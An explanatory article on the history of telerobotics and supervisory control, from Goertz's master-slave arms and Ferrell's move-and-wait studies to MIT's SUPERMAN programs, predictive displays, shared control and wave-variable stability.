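# Human supervision of remote and autonomous machines: the history of telerobotics and supervisory control, and its unsolved problems

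## What supervisory control is, and how it differs from remote control

In supervisory control, a person gives a machine goals and instructions through a computer, watches it work, and steps in when something goes wrong. The machine makes the moment-to-moment corrections itself. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed it in the 1960s for mechanical arms on the Moon and beyond, because radio signals take too long to travel there and back for anyone to steer an arm smoothly by hand. People now supervise Mars rovers, drones, missile batteries, driverless taxis and AI software agents in broadly the same way.

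Supervisory control differs from ordinary remote control in who closes the *control loop*, the repeated cycle of measuring what a machine is doing, comparing that with what it should be doing, and correcting the difference. The driver of a radio-controlled toy car does all of this herself. Under supervisory control, a computer runs the loop and the person interacts with the computer.

### Taking off a nut, by hand and by program

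An operator on a ship might have to remove a nut from a bolt on the seabed, using a television picture and a control arm. In *Superman*, Brooks and Sheridan (1979) used this task in an MIT laboratory as a stand-in for undersea work, and described how a person and a program each do it.

In direct teleoperation, the operator moves a "master" arm and the remote "slave" arm copies her movements. She brings the gripper to the nut, lines it up, closes it, turns it 180 degrees and pulls back to test whether the nut has come free. If it hasn't, she turns the gripper back and starts again. Some master arms have force reflection, in which motors transmit the forces on the remote arm to her hand, so she can feel the nut resist. With others, she has to judge by the picture. Either way, the tenth half-turn takes as much of her attention as the first, and the arm stops moving when she does.

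Under supervisory control she still brings the gripper to the nut herself, since the computer has no record of where the nut is. Then she starts a stored program, which Brooks and Sheridan called NUT-OFF. Its fourteen lines come to this:

1. Take the gripper's present position as the starting point.
2. Grip the nut with a set force and turn it 180 degrees.
3. Pull back by 300 counts, the arm's own units of distance.
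4. If the force against the pull is greater than 100, the nut is still on the bolt. Undo the pull, open the gripper and go back to step 1's position.
5. If the force is less than 100, the nut is free. Stop, and return control to the operator.

A second program, NUT-IN-BOX, makes the gripper carry whatever it is holding to a box in a known place and drop it there. The operator can link the two programs in sequence and assign them to one button.

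Step 4 makes this different from playing back a recording. The program compares a sensor reading with a number at the arm, as many times as needed, replacing the test the operator made by hand and eye. This test is cruder than hers, because a gripper that slipped off the nut would also meet little resistance, and the program would record that as success.

### Sheridan's definitions

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Thomas Sheridan, the professor of mechanical engineering who supervised the SUPERMAN work at MIT. His *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* defines teleoperation as the extension of a person's sensing and manipulation to a remote place. The machine needs, at a minimum, sensors, arms and hands, a vehicle to carry them, and communication channels to and from the operator. Both ways of removing the nut are teleoperation in this sense. In "direct" teleoperation,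 the person controls every movement continuously.

Telepresence is an ideal in which the operator receives enough information about the remote site, in a natural enough form, to feel physically present there. A stricter version also requires the machine to be as dexterous as the operator's bare hands.

A telerobot is a remote machine that carries out parts of a task using its own sensing and computing, under a human supervisor. The supervisor sends it goals, constraints, contingency plans, suggestions and orders. She receives reports of progress and difficulty, along with raw sensor data if she asks for it. Sheridan treats telerobotics and supervisory control as mostly the same thing, although a supervised machine doesn't have to be far away. For example, a pilot managing an autopilot supervises the machine she is sitting in. Sheridan's later survey, *Teleoperation, telerobotics and telepresence*,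 accordingly treats the telerobot as a model for any complex vehicle or process with many separate automatic controls.

The handbook chapter *Telerobotics*, by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, quotes his strictest definition of supervisory control, in which the human is "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" that itself closes the control loop. The human gives orders only now and then but receives information all the time. The National Research Council's workshop report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, also gives a much looser definition, which covers starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. By that definition, a person who sets a thermostat is a supervisor. The workshop concluded that the field needed both the strict and the broad versions.

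"Telerobot" is used just as loosely. The National Research Council's *Telerobotics* (1995) applies the word to any robot that a human controls at a distance, however little the robot does on its own, but notes that Sheridan uses it more narrowly. His sense is more useful here because it distinguishes an arm that copies a person's hand movements from one that runs NUT-OFF.

### The two computers

Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, divides the computer between person and task into two. A *human-interactive computer* sits with the operator and works in terms that people understand. A *task-interactive computer* sits with the machine and runs its motors and sensors. If the nut were on a real seabed, the traffic would look roughly like this:

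| Link | Outward | Back | How often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator and human-interactive computer | Button presses, arm positions to record, force limits | Camera picture, program line now running, warnings | Orders occasionally, displays all the time |
| Human-interactive and task-interactive computers | Coded program, "stop", "continue" | Positions, forces, steps completed | As the channel allows |
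| Task-interactive computer and arm | Motor commands | Joint positions and forces | Continuously |

Sheridan expects the middle link to be limited, either because the channel carries little data or delays it, or because one human-interactive computer has to divide its time among several machines. Direct teleoperation would have to send every hand movement across that link and every force back. As a rough guide to how much data that involves, the MIT system sampled the master arm ten times a second when the operator taught it a continuous movement. A half-turn under NUT-OFF needs only one recorded end position, sent once. The fast control loop runs at the remote end, so a slow channel delays the next command or report but not the turning of the nut.

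*監視制御とは* (Inagaki, 2018), a Japanese introduction to the subject, explains that the human-interactive computer also interprets the person's instructions for the computer below it, then analyses the signals that return and presents them in a form the person can easily follow. In some systems it also gives advice. Sheridan compares the advising part to an organisation's research staff and the commanding part to its production staff. He also points out that the operator has a mental model of the process and the computers have models of their own, and that these models may not agree with one another or with the actual seabed. He calls the degree of agreement *calibration*.

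### What the supervisor does

Sheridan says the human-interactive computer should help a supervisor plan, teach, monitor, discover when the machine has failed or finished, intervene, and learn. Discovering failure or completion is the purpose of monitoring, so these six functions can be reduced to five.

Planning to remove the nut means deciding where to put it, how strong a pull should count as "still attached", and which positions to fix in advance. Brooks and Sheridan wrote NUT-OFF relative to wherever the gripper starts, because the next nut may sit at any angle, but gave the box an absolute position because it never moves.

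Teaching means giving the machine its instructions. The operator can show it what to do by moving the arm into place and pressing a button to record the position, or she can tell it in symbols, such as "if the force is greater than 100". The MIT Sea Grant's *Telemanipulators for Underwater Tasks* (1976), a briefing for the marine industry, describes teaching by demonstration alone, in which the operator drives the arm through the twisting of a bolt once and the arm then repeats it. NUT-OFF uses both methods because the operator can't express a condition by moving the arm.

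While the program runs, the operator monitors it on two displays. One shows the camera picture, and on the other a pointer moves down the program as each line executes. If the arm strikes something, the computer sounds rapid beeps, flashes a message and backs the arm off to relieve the force. No alarm sounds if the gripper slips off the nut, so she has to notice that in the camera picture.

The MIT system gave the operator several ways to intervene. A stop button halted the arm, after which the operator could continue, jump to another part of the program or return to manual control. Pulling on the master arm gave the operator manual control at once, and a red panic button cut the power. The master was seldom in the same pose as the slave when the operator took over, so switching directly to manual control would have made the slave arm jump. The computer kept the mismatch at first and removed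 it gradually as the operator worked. Intervening also includes rewriting the program when its method is wrong for the job.

Finally, the supervisor learns from one job how to do the next better. After a dozen corroded nuts, she might raise the force limit and save the new version. Brooks and Sheridan's 1979 list didn't include learning. Its five functions were to plan, teach, monitor, correct and *trust*, which meant relying on subordinates to do as she directed. Trust may have been left off the 1984 list because it is less a task than a condition for leaving the arm alone.

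### Who has control, and when

A human and a computer can divide a task in two ways. In *shared control*, both act on it at the same time. Niemeyer and colleagues give the example of a proposed surgical robot that adds the motion of a beating heart to the surgeon's commands, so that she can operate as if the heart were still. In removing a nut, the operator could turn it while the computer kept the grip steady. In *traded control*, control of the whole task passes back and forth. NUT-OFF uses traded control, since the operator places the gripper, the computer removes the nut, and the operator then gets the arm back. The operator has to know who is in control, so the MIT arm gave a small jerk whenever control returned to her. Engineers also use scales called levels of automation, which range from the human doing everything to the computer doing everything.

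*Latency* is the time a signal takes to travel between operator and machine. Some authors count it one way and others count the round trip, which doubles the figure. Niemeyer and colleagues report a round trip of 6 to 7 seconds for ROTEX, a German robot arm that flew on the Space Shuttle in 1993. For ROKVISS, a later German arm on the International Space Station with a direct radio link, they give about 20 milliseconds but don't say whether that is one way or round trip. The delay for the Mars rovers is several minutes.

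Another set of terms describes whether a person can still affect what the machine does. With a human *in the loop*, the machine waits for the operator's approval before it acts. With a human *on the loop*, it acts unless she stops it. With the human *out of the loop*, it acts and nobody can intervene in time. The same program can run in all three ways. The MIT system's step mode, which executed one line per button press, put the operator in the loop. In normal mode she was on the loop, because she could press the stop button. If a vehicle on the seabed lost contact with the ship and kept working on the nut, as Brooks and Sheridan thought a remote vehicle should be able to do, she would be out of the loop.

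Authors don't use these terms consistently. Niemeyer and colleagues apply "human-in-the-loop" to telerobotics in general, including both a slave arm that exactly follows a joystick and a Mars rover that finds its own way to a goal. Psychologists use "out of the loop" differently, for a person who could intervene but has lost *situation awareness*, the knowledge of what is happening in the process, what it means and what will happen next. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a system keeps a human in the loop unless its author explains what the machine does if the human does nothing.

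### What the designers have to settle

Human-systems engineering is the design of a machine together with the people who run it. In supervisory control, much of the work goes into displays. Sheridan describes a stick-figure arm drawn over the delayed video to show where the real arm will be, and simulators that let the operator try a command before sending it. One stubborn problem is how to let operators feel what a remote gripper touches on the skin of the hand that guides it. When Sheridan wrote, designers had had more success drawing the pressure pattern on a screen.

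Designers choose how much an operator should give commands by pointing and demonstrating, and how much by typing or speaking. They also choose how the computer responds to a nonsensical command. The MIT console, for example, displayed an error message and cleared the entry.

In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan give the unpredictable parts of a task to the operator and the well-defined subtasks to the machine. Sheridan's account of the same policy, quoted in the SUPERMAN report, leaves the operator with whatever the designers could not specify. Engineers automate what they can predict, he said, and "we hope the human supervisor will take care of what we don't understand".

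Training and staffing depend on how control is shared between the person and the machine. The MIT team fitted the arm with weaker fuses for beginners, so that their mistakes would cut the current sooner. Sheridan wrote that many telerobots can be supervised from one command station. He also asked whether one person should control both a vehicle and its arm or two people should take one each, and said that nobody really knew.

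### A short timeline

Raymond Goertz built master-slave arms for handling radioactive materials at Argonne National Laboratory in the 1940s, and had built electrically driven ones by 1954. William Ferrell published experiments on delayed manipulation in 1965. In 1966 the remotely operated vehicle CURV raised a lost hydrogen bomb from the sea off Palomares, Spain. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control in 1967, and SUPERMAN followed in 1979. ROTEX became the first telerobot in space in 1993. In 2001 a surgeon in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg by direct teleoperation. In the 2010s and 2020s, people began supervising driverless taxis and AI software agents.

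## The Argonne manipulators and direct control by hand

In the late 1940s, Raymond Goertz and his colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, built the first master-slave arms, which had no computer in them. The arms let workers handle radioactive material inside a "hot cell", a room with walls thick enough to protect people outside from gamma rays. The worker stood outside and watched through a shielded window or a set of mirrors.

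Goertz (1961) explained in *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment* that an object can move in three directions and turn about three axes, so such an arm needs six independent motions, plus a seventh to grip. Argonne's first electric arm had a separate control for each motion. It carried loads well enough, but operators did finer work by trial and error, partly because the controls didn't stay lined up with the arm. When the arm turned to face the other way, the knob for twisting the tongs worked in reverse.

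Goertz's remedy was to have the operator move a master arm by hand while a slave arm in the cell copied its movements. Argonne's report *Master-Slave Manipulator* described the machine as the first complete one of its kind known to exist. Sheridan dates the invention to about 1945, as does *Working From Home* (Haugo, 2018), a history of robot operators' displays. That looks a few years too early. The Argonne report seems to date from March 1949, Goertz applied for his patent that December, and he placed the earlier, switch-controlled arm in the late forties.

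### Tapes and cables

Goertz's patent, *Remote-control manipulator* (1953), describes three versions. The simplest is a straight tube through the wall, with a handle on one end and tongs on the other. Squeezing the handle pulls a cable that runs over pulleys and along the tube, then branches to the two jaws. A spring opens the jaws when the operator lets go. With this version, the operator can turn the tongs and grip with them, but can't carry anything across the cell.

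The other two versions go over the top of the wall and allow all seven motions. A vertical shaft hangs from each end of a horizontal tube, with the handle at the bottom of one shaft and the tongs at the bottom of the other. In the most elaborate version, continuous loops of tape link the gears at the handle to matching gears at the tongs, so the tongs tilt and twist with the operator's wrist. Other loops make the two shafts swing and rotate together.

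A taut tape transmits force in both directions. If the tongs run into a shelf, the handle stops too, and the operator feels it. Goertz called an arm with this property *bilateral* and considered the property very important. He described manipulation as "a series of collisions with motions and forces mixed in", since a gripper has to bump into an object before it can pick it up. An arm that yields on contact keeps those collisions gentle. Goertz warned that an unyielding arm could easily puncture the skin of an aircraft or spacecraft.

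The tapes also kept the operator close to the work. Goertz said most people were content with the mechanical arms, but he wasn't, because an arm that passes through a wall has to stay at that wall.

### Force reflection by wire

By 1954 Goertz had electric versions, which replaced each tape with a pair of motors, one on each arm. When position sensors detected a difference between the positions of the two arms, an amplifier drove the motors in opposite directions with equal torque. One motor pulled the slave arm towards the master's position, and the other pulled the master back towards the slave's. The operator could therefore feel a load even though no sensor measured force.

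Niemeyer and colleagues give the modern form of this scheme. For two identical arms, it comes to two equations:

- Force on master = −K × (master position − slave position) − B × (master velocity − slave velocity)
- Force on slave = −K × (slave position − master position) − B × (slave velocity − master velocity)

K is the stiffness, the number of newtons of force for each metre of difference in position between the arms. B is the damping, which resists any difference in their speeds. Together they act like a spring and a shock absorber connecting the two arms.

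Suppose K is 500 newtons per metre and B is 20 newtons per metre per second. The slave hits a wall at 0.20 metres, and the operator keeps pushing until the master is at 0.22 metres. Once her hand stops, the damping terms are zero. The slave presses on the wall with 500 × 0.02 = 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, and the master presses back on her hand with the same force. If she pushes 2 centimetres further, she feels 20 newtons. While her hand is still moving at 0.1 metres per second and the slave has stopped, damping adds 20 × 0.1 = 2 newtons.

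With K at 100, she would have to push 10 centimetres past the wall to feel the same 10 newtons. Goertz found that a springy connection like this made brief forces hard to detect, and he recommended keeping the stiffness fairly high.

One drawback is that the operator feels the slave's weight and friction even when it is touching nothing, because the slave moves only when it has fallen slightly behind the master. A designer can instead put a force sensor on the tip of the slave and send only that reading to the master. Contact then feels clearer, but Niemeyer and colleagues warn that the arms become less stable. Against a hard surface, a small push produces a large force, which can throw the master back and start an oscillation. Signal delay can make either arrangement unstable.

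An electric cable could connect the master and slave arms in places where tapes couldn't. NASA's *Improved Electromechanical Master-Slave Manipulator* (1968) describes a later Argonne arm whose slave half could ride on a mobile support. The arm could lift 50 pounds, and the operator could choose to feel all, half or a fifth of the load. At the lowest setting, a 50-pound load would feel like 10 pounds. The main limit on distance was now how well the operator could see, and the Argonne engineers favoured a television camera that followed the operator's head movements.

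Goertz's group also tested master and slave arms that were out of alignment. Placing the slave arms higher than the master, lower or off to one side made no difference. But when their directions of movement differed by about 30 degrees, operators first made the wrong movement and then corrected it, and the work took considerably longer. Collisions weren't necessarily harder, because operators could still feel contact.

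### How much slower than bare hands

The Aerospace Medical Laboratory timed people working with the Model 8, Argonne's eighth master-slave design. Goertz recalled that jobs took six to ten times as long as with bare hands. He thought this was optimistic, because the testers had picked jobs that the manipulator could do, and it would never finish many others. Argonne estimated that master-slave arms were about ten times as fast as switch-controlled ones. A job that took one minute by hand might then take eight minutes with the Model 8 and well over an hour with switches. This comparison is rough because the two ratios come from different sets of tasks.

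Draper's *Human factors in telemanipulation* reviews about fifteen years of work with these machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, along with studies from elsewhere. One experiment separated the effect of the arm from the effect of the camera. People did a task by hand while looking straight at it, by hand while watching it on television, and with an electric arm while watching it on television. The arm affected performance far more than the television did.

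Draper attributes much of this to the friction and inertia of the master. People end a reach with a series of small corrections, which contain movements of up to about 9 cycles per second with a bare hand but only 3 with one of the best arms then available. Operators also had trouble with an early electric arm that could move at no more than 0.61 metres per second, until engineers changed the gears to allow 0.91. The work was tiring, and although one person could operate an arm for four hours without a break, Draper recommends stopping after two.

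The evidence that force feedback helps operators is mixed. In one experiment it significantly reduced errors and the forces on the equipment, but didn't significantly shorten the task. In another it saved time at first, but the advantage disappeared with practice. Other experiments found that it saved time on average, but one had too little data, one used different arms with and without it, and in a third the results varied greatly from person to person. When operators lost force feedback, they began to move the arm a little, check where it was, and move it again.

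These results support using force feedback to protect equipment more than to save time. Draper expects it to help most when the camera can't show what is happening, for example because of dust or because a part is out of sight. He doesn't think it is essential to good work, and suggests it might be worth giving up if that made the master lighter.

The arms sold even at these speeds, because working inside a hot cell with bare hands was not a real alternative. Central Research Laboratories, which made the Model 8, has installed more than 7,800 manipulators in 22 countries, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Getting a handle on improved operation*.

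### CURV and the spread under the sea

By the 1960s the American, Soviet and French navies were experimenting with mechanical arms and television cameras on underwater vehicles. Oil and cable-laying companies then adopted them to replace divers, especially as the work went deeper.

In 1966 the US Navy used CURV, a submersible controlled from the surface through a cable, to raise a hydrogen bomb that had fallen from an aircraft into the sea off Palomares, Spain. Without a cable, signals under water generally have to travel as sound, which Haugo says takes about one second per kilometre for the round trip. An operator two kilometres away would wait about two seconds to see the effect of each movement. With a cable, the delay is too short to notice, so she can steer continuously.

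Cables can also break. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011, operators sent a tracked robot called Quince into the Unit 2 reactor building. Over six missions it climbed stairs, opened doors and measured radiation and water levels. On the way back from the last mission its cable broke, and Quince was stranded because it depended on continuous instructions from its operators. It was still on the third floor in 2018.

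### Why surgeons still steer by hand

Draper argued that remotely operated arms do best where the surroundings are dangerous, the work needs dexterity, and events are too unpredictable for a robot. But surgery shows that direct control of an arm can be worthwhile even when the operator is not in danger.

A surgeon using the da Vinci system, on the market since 1999, moves instruments inside the patient through small incisions. Such a telerobot can scale down her movements, so that at a ratio of five to one, 5 centimetres of hand movement becomes 1 centimetre at the instrument. If she runs out of room, she can disconnect the controls, move her hands back to a comfortable position and reconnect, much as one lifts a computer mouse off the desk. The ZEUS robot, used for the 2001 operation between New York and Strasbourg, had no force feedback, so the surgeon worked by sight alone.

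Software could in principle take over parts of an operation, but someone has to decide which parts. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a suturing step that only occasionally needs a human. If the designers can't tell in advance which stitches will need one, the robot has to hand over every stitch, and the automation saves the surgeon little work. The robot can instead ask for help whenever its confidence is low, but then the safety margin depends on how well it detects its own failures.

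### Humanoid robots

People also operate some of the humanoid robots of 2025 and 2026 from a distance, either to finish a chore that the robot's own software can't manage or to collect training data. To collect data, the operator does the chore through the robot while a computer records the camera images and her movements. In *imitation learning*, a program uses many such recordings to learn to produce similar movements by itself. An attempt to build an autonomous robot can therefore create more work for human operators for a time.

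Viewers may therefore learn little about a robot's autonomy from a successful demonstration unless the company discloses whether anyone was operating it. The learned program may also perform poorly in situations the operators never recorded, which are where it is most likely to need a person again.

### Shared control today

In much current research, the operator still controls the robot by hand while a computer improves her input. Hagenow and colleagues surveyed 195 papers on shared control, published from 2020 to 2024 in two robotics journals and a conference. In 111 of them, the main aim was to improve the quality of the operator's input. Another 43 tried to reduce the amount of input required, 31 tried to free some of the operator's time, and 10 tried to let one person work with several robots. Joysticks, keyboards and similar devices were the most common means of control, used in 54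 papers. Only 4 papers used spoken or written language, although that number was rising towards the end of the period.

One common method is the *virtual fixture*, software that confines the operator's movement to a safe region or nudges it along a path, such as the correct path for a surgeon's needle. Another method splits the job, so that the operator moves a robot arm while the computer aims the camera.

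In *input blending*, the computer estimates what the operator is reaching for and combines its own command with hers. Suppose she commands the arm to move straight ahead at 10 centimetres per second, and the computer calculates that it should go left at the same speed. If her command counts for 70 per cent and the computer's for 30, the arm moves ahead at 7 centimetres per second and left at 3. This helps if she wants the object on the left, but if she wants the one in front of her, she has to steer against the computer's command. Some designs reduce the computer's share when its information gets worse; one returns control to the operator when the robot's vision degrades.

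It is hard to say which of these methods works best. Of the 195 papers, 41 had fewer than two participants, which usually meant the researchers tested the system informally or not at all. Among the studies with more than two, the median was 10. Researchers often invented measures for their own tasks, and the field has no common benchmark for comparing results.

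## The MIT time-delay experiments and the first supervisory control

Controlling a remote arm by hand works well only if the operator sees the result of each movement almost at once. Radio signals take about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so someone on Earth who moves a master arm has to wait at least 2.6 seconds to see a slave arm on the Moon respond. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) gives a round trip of five to six seconds for signals sent through a relay satellite.

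Suppose an operator uses a joystick to steer the arm towards a rock at 5 centimetres per second, and lets go when the picture shows the gripper at the rock. The picture is already 1.3 seconds old, and her command to stop takes another 1.3 seconds to arrive, so the gripper travels 13 centimetres too far. If she brings it back the same way, she overshoots by 13 centimetres in the other direction, and this can repeat indefinitely. At 1 centimetre per second she would overshoot by only 2.6 centimetres, but she would need 50 seconds to reach something half a metre away.

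NASA was already paying for research on the problem at Stanford University. Adams (1961), in *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, had people follow a moving target through a transmission lag. They couldn't stop and wait for the picture, because the target would have moved on. But most objects a remote arm has to pick up stay still, so its operator can wait.

### Move and wait

At MIT, Sheridan and his doctoral student William Ferrell studied how delay affects manipulation. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963), they timed people on one simple task and concluded that, under some conditions, they could use measurements that didn't depend on the delay to predict how long the task would take with one. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1965), Ferrell tested both simple and complex tasks. Black describes Ferrell's "minimal manipulator" as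 a rudimentary device that could move in two directions and grasp.

Most of Ferrell's operators worked the same way without being told to. They made a movement, held still until the picture caught up, then made the next one. Ferrell called this "move-and-wait". Each movement is *open-loop*, meaning the operator completes it without seeing its effect. Because she then waits, she corrects the arm's actual position rather than an old one, so the arm doesn't swing back and forth. Ferrell's operators could do fairly precise work, but slowly. McCandlish (1967) recalled in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* that some people had thought a delay would make remote manipulation impossible.

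The extra time follows a simple rule:

T = T₀ + N × (d + r)

T is the time the task takes with the delay, T₀ is the time without it, N is the number of waits, and d is the round-trip delay. r is a small extra time for things like the operator's reaction to the updated picture. Black later found that each wait added slightly more time than the delay itself.

Suppose a task takes 8 seconds without a delay and requires 10 waits with one, and r is 0.4 seconds. With a direct link to the Moon, where the delay is 2.6 seconds, the task takes 8 + 10 × (2.6 + 0.4) = 38 seconds. Through a relay satellite with a six-second delay, it takes 8 + 10 × (6 + 0.4) = 72 seconds. A faster arm would hardly help, because waiting accounts for most of the time in both cases. Halving the number of waits would save 15 seconds with the direct link and 32 with the satellite.

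The number of waits depends on how precise the task is. Ferrell measured difficulty as the logarithm of the distance moved divided by the error allowed at the end. Moving 20 centimetres to within 1 centimetre gives a ratio of 20, and halving the allowed error doubles the ratio to 40. Black reports that the number of waits rose linearly with the logarithm, so each halving of the allowed error added about the same number of waits. This makes sense if every blind movement misses by roughly the same fraction of its length, since each correction then shrinks the error by about the same factor.

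### The test with a full-sized arm

Black, another of Sheridan's students, wanted to know whether Ferrell's results would hold for a conventional arm. He used an Argonne E-2, an electric master-slave arm with six independent motions and a grip, and switched off its force feedback. To delay the picture by 3.5 seconds, he ran one tape through two video recorders, so that the second played back what the first had just recorded. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and placed a plate with a hole in it over a peg. Each task had an easier and a harder version, and the students did 360 trials in all, half of them with the delay. Black had also tried longer jobs, such as joining nuts and bolts, but people found these very tiring with a delay.

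All three students adopted move-and-wait, although none knew of the earlier studies. With the delay, the tasks took about ten times as long. Black considered the round number a coincidence, and a different delay would have given a different ratio. When he plotted average completion times against the number of waits, the points fell close to a straight line, as Ferrell's rule predicts. The sample was small, but the rule had now worked on two very different arms.

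The delay hindered the students most at the end of each task, when they were lining up an object and putting it down. This stage took a larger share of the total time with the delay than without it. Part of the problem was judging depth on a flat television picture. Without the delay, the students could move the object rapidly back and forth around its final position until it looked right, but this was impossible with a 3.5-second delay.

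The effect of hole size was less consistent. With the plate, a tighter hole made a clear difference only when there was a delay. With the peg, the difference was clear without the delay and doubtful with it, partly because the three students responded differently.

Waiting was also hard work, because the students had to hold the master still for 3.5 seconds at a time and even their breathing could move it. Without force feedback, they sometimes pressed the gripper into the table so hard that the arm could only move upwards, and they wasted several moves before they noticed. Black recommended a brake to lock the master during waits and a simple visual display of force.

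### Why delayed forces make control unstable

Black preferred a visual display because Ferrell had shown in 1966 that delayed forces on the operator's hand make control unstable. Move-and-wait relies on the operator keeping her hand still, but a delayed force pushes it.

Suppose the slave arm is on the Moon, has a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, and sends back the force it meets. The operator moves her hand at 5 centimetres per second, and the slave runs into a wall. She feels nothing for 2.6 seconds, by which time her hand is 13 centimetres past the wall's position. Even if she stops as soon as she feels the contact, the force on her hand keeps rising for another 2.6 seconds, to 500 × 0.13 = 65 newtons. If this pushes her hand back, the slave copies that movement, and she doesn't feel the result for another 2.6 seconds. The arm can swing in and out of contact with the wall.

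Sheridan thought brief force feedback might still be useful. A sudden or unusually large force could reach the operator's hand for a moment if the slave meanwhile stopped following the master, or followed it less strongly. The master would then have to return to where it had been before the push.

### The 1967 proposal

Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, proposed putting a computer at the remote end to make limited decisions of its own while a person at "home base" supervised it. They had in mind complicated work on the Moon and beyond, where the operator would have to cope with both the delay and surroundings she couldn't observe directly. Sheridan adds that a remote computer can be useful even without a delay, because it can react faster than a distant operator when the arm is about to hit or drop something.

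Under Ferrell's rule, the proposal reduces the number of waits. The remote computer makes its corrections locally, and the operator waits only to find out whether the whole movement worked. If a program could do the ten-wait task as quickly as a person working without a delay, the task would need only one wait and would take 8 + 3 = 11 seconds on the Moon instead of 38.

This requires a language the operator can use to instruct the machine. McCandlish wanted the supervisor to be able to give complex instructions, confident that the machine would either carry them out or request more. He also quoted a warning that making the language richer and closer to ordinary speech can create more work for the operator, who has to fit what she means to what the formal system can accept.

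### McCandlish's simulation

McCandlish had already tested a simple version of the idea for his MIT master's thesis, submitted in June 1966. He programmed a computer to display a two-dimensional scene with a pair of fingers, a block and a hole. The operator used knobs to set the speed of the fingers, picked up the block and put it in the hole.

Three operators, including McCandlish, first did this without automatic help. They took an average of 85 seconds with no delay, 122 with a 3.2-second delay, 180 with 8 seconds, and 259 with 12.8 seconds. By Ferrell's rule, each extra second of delay should add about one second per wait, so these times suggest about 12 waits for delays up to 8 seconds and 16 or 17 beyond that. The longest delay therefore seems to have made the operators less efficient as well as lengthening each wait.

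McCandlish then added three programs, which used simulated touch and load sensors. One gripped and lifted the block, another lowered it and searched for the hole, and the third set it down and let go. While a program was running, the computer ignored the operator's knobs, although she could switch the program off. She still had to bring the fingers to the block, and the block near the hole, by hand. Two operators, whom McCandlish identifies by their initials, produced these averages with a 12.8-second delay:

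| Programs available | D.B.: commands | D.B.: time | K.C.: commands | K.C.: time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.2 | 260 s | 24.2 | 230 s |
| None, repeated later | 30.3 | 210 s | – | – |
| Two (no grip-and-lift) | 27.1 | 236 s | 18.4 | 228 s |
| All three | 20.5 | 207 s | 16.4 | 286 s |

With all three programs, both operators gave about a third fewer commands. They said the task was much easier, and they looked less strained. But the programs didn't reliably save time. D.B. had objected to giving them up, but after more practice he was almost as fast without them. K.C. was slower with all three. The number of errors didn't change significantly. With no delay, the programs made the task take about 50 per cent longer, which irritated both men.

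McCandlish had expected the programs to save time by eliminating waits, but the operators still waited to check that each step had worked. They also wanted to see the picture while a program was running, to make sure it was doing what they had intended. Each program stopped all motion before it began, and the simulated block was so sluggish that it sometimes drifted well out of position before stopping. The simulation shows that a computer can take over much of an operator's work without finishing the job any sooner, though two people doing one simple task can't show how fast supervisory control is in general.

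McCandlish also tested how much the operator needed to see. He replaced the moving picture with a still one that appeared for 0.6 seconds every 4.2 seconds. One inexperienced operator took 176 seconds with the still pictures and 140 with short glimpses of a moving one, but he did the still-picture runs first and may have improved with practice. Two other operators showed no significant difference in average time. McCandlish concluded that a low-capacity channel might be enough, or that several operators could share a channel.

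### Predictive displays

A predictive display can also reduce the number of waits by helping the operator guess what the arm will do. Each command goes to both the real arm and a computer model of it. The model responds immediately, and the computer draws its position over the delayed picture, for example as a stick figure. The operator can then confidently make a longer movement before she stops to check, which Sheridan says can save several cycles of moving and waiting. Noyes and Sheridan demonstrated this for a manipulator arm in 1984, but when Sheridan reviewed the field a few years later, nobody had yet done it for an arm on a moving vehicle.

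The idea of a predictor is about as old as supervisory control. *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay* (Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn, 1966) describes tests at Stanford of a predictor for driving a vehicle with a 2.6-second delay. Thirty people took part in the tests, which covered speeds of 2 to 5 miles an hour. At 5 miles an hour, a vehicle travels almost 6 metres before a steering command takes effect.

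A predictive display lets the operator keep control of the movement, and the remote machine needs no judgement of its own. But the prediction is only as accurate as the computer's model, which includes the commands sent to the arm but may not include a loose rock or a gripper about to slip. Sheridan suggested that the operator could mark a moving object in successive pictures so that the computer could work out where it was going. If the object then moved unexpectedly, the operator would still find out only after the delay.

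Designers can also combine prediction with supervisory control, as they did for ROTEX, the German arm on the Space Shuttle. Niemeyer and colleagues explain that operators on the ground first tested and adjusted a task in a simulation with no delay, then sent it to the real arm, which used its own sensors to carry it out. Data from the arm updated the simulation. Niemeyer and colleagues say that people can't feasibly steer a robot directly from pictures delayed by a few seconds or more. Black's students managed it, so direct steering may be very slow rather than infeasible, at least for simple tasks.

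### Making delayed forces stable

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, control theorists began finding ways to send forces back through a delay without making the arms unstable. Many of these methods use a property called *passivity*. A passive system can't give out more energy than it has stored or received. Springs and dampers are passive, and connecting two passive systems produces another one. If the arms, the link between them and everything they touch are all passive, the whole system should be stable. Designers can therefore check an arm's stability without knowing how stiff a wall it will meet.

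A delayed link that sends ordinary measurements of velocity and force can break this rule. Power is force multiplied by velocity, and each end combines its own measurement with an old one from the other end. The power going into the link therefore no longer matches the power coming out, so the link can feed extra energy to the arms.

*Wave variables* avoid this by combining velocity and force before sending them:

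- Outgoing wave: u = (b × velocity + force) / √(2b)
- Returning wave: v = (b × velocity − force) / √(2b)

The designer chooses the constant b, called the wave impedance. With these definitions, force × velocity = ½u² − ½v², where ½u² is the power going out to the slave, ½v² is the power coming back, and neither can be negative.

For example, if b is 20 newtons per metre per second, the velocity is 0.1 metres per second and the force is 10 newtons, then ½u² is 1.8 watts and ½v² is 0.8 watts. The difference is 1 watt, which equals the force times the velocity (10 × 0.1). A delay makes each wave arrive later but can't add energy to it, so the link is passive however long the delay.

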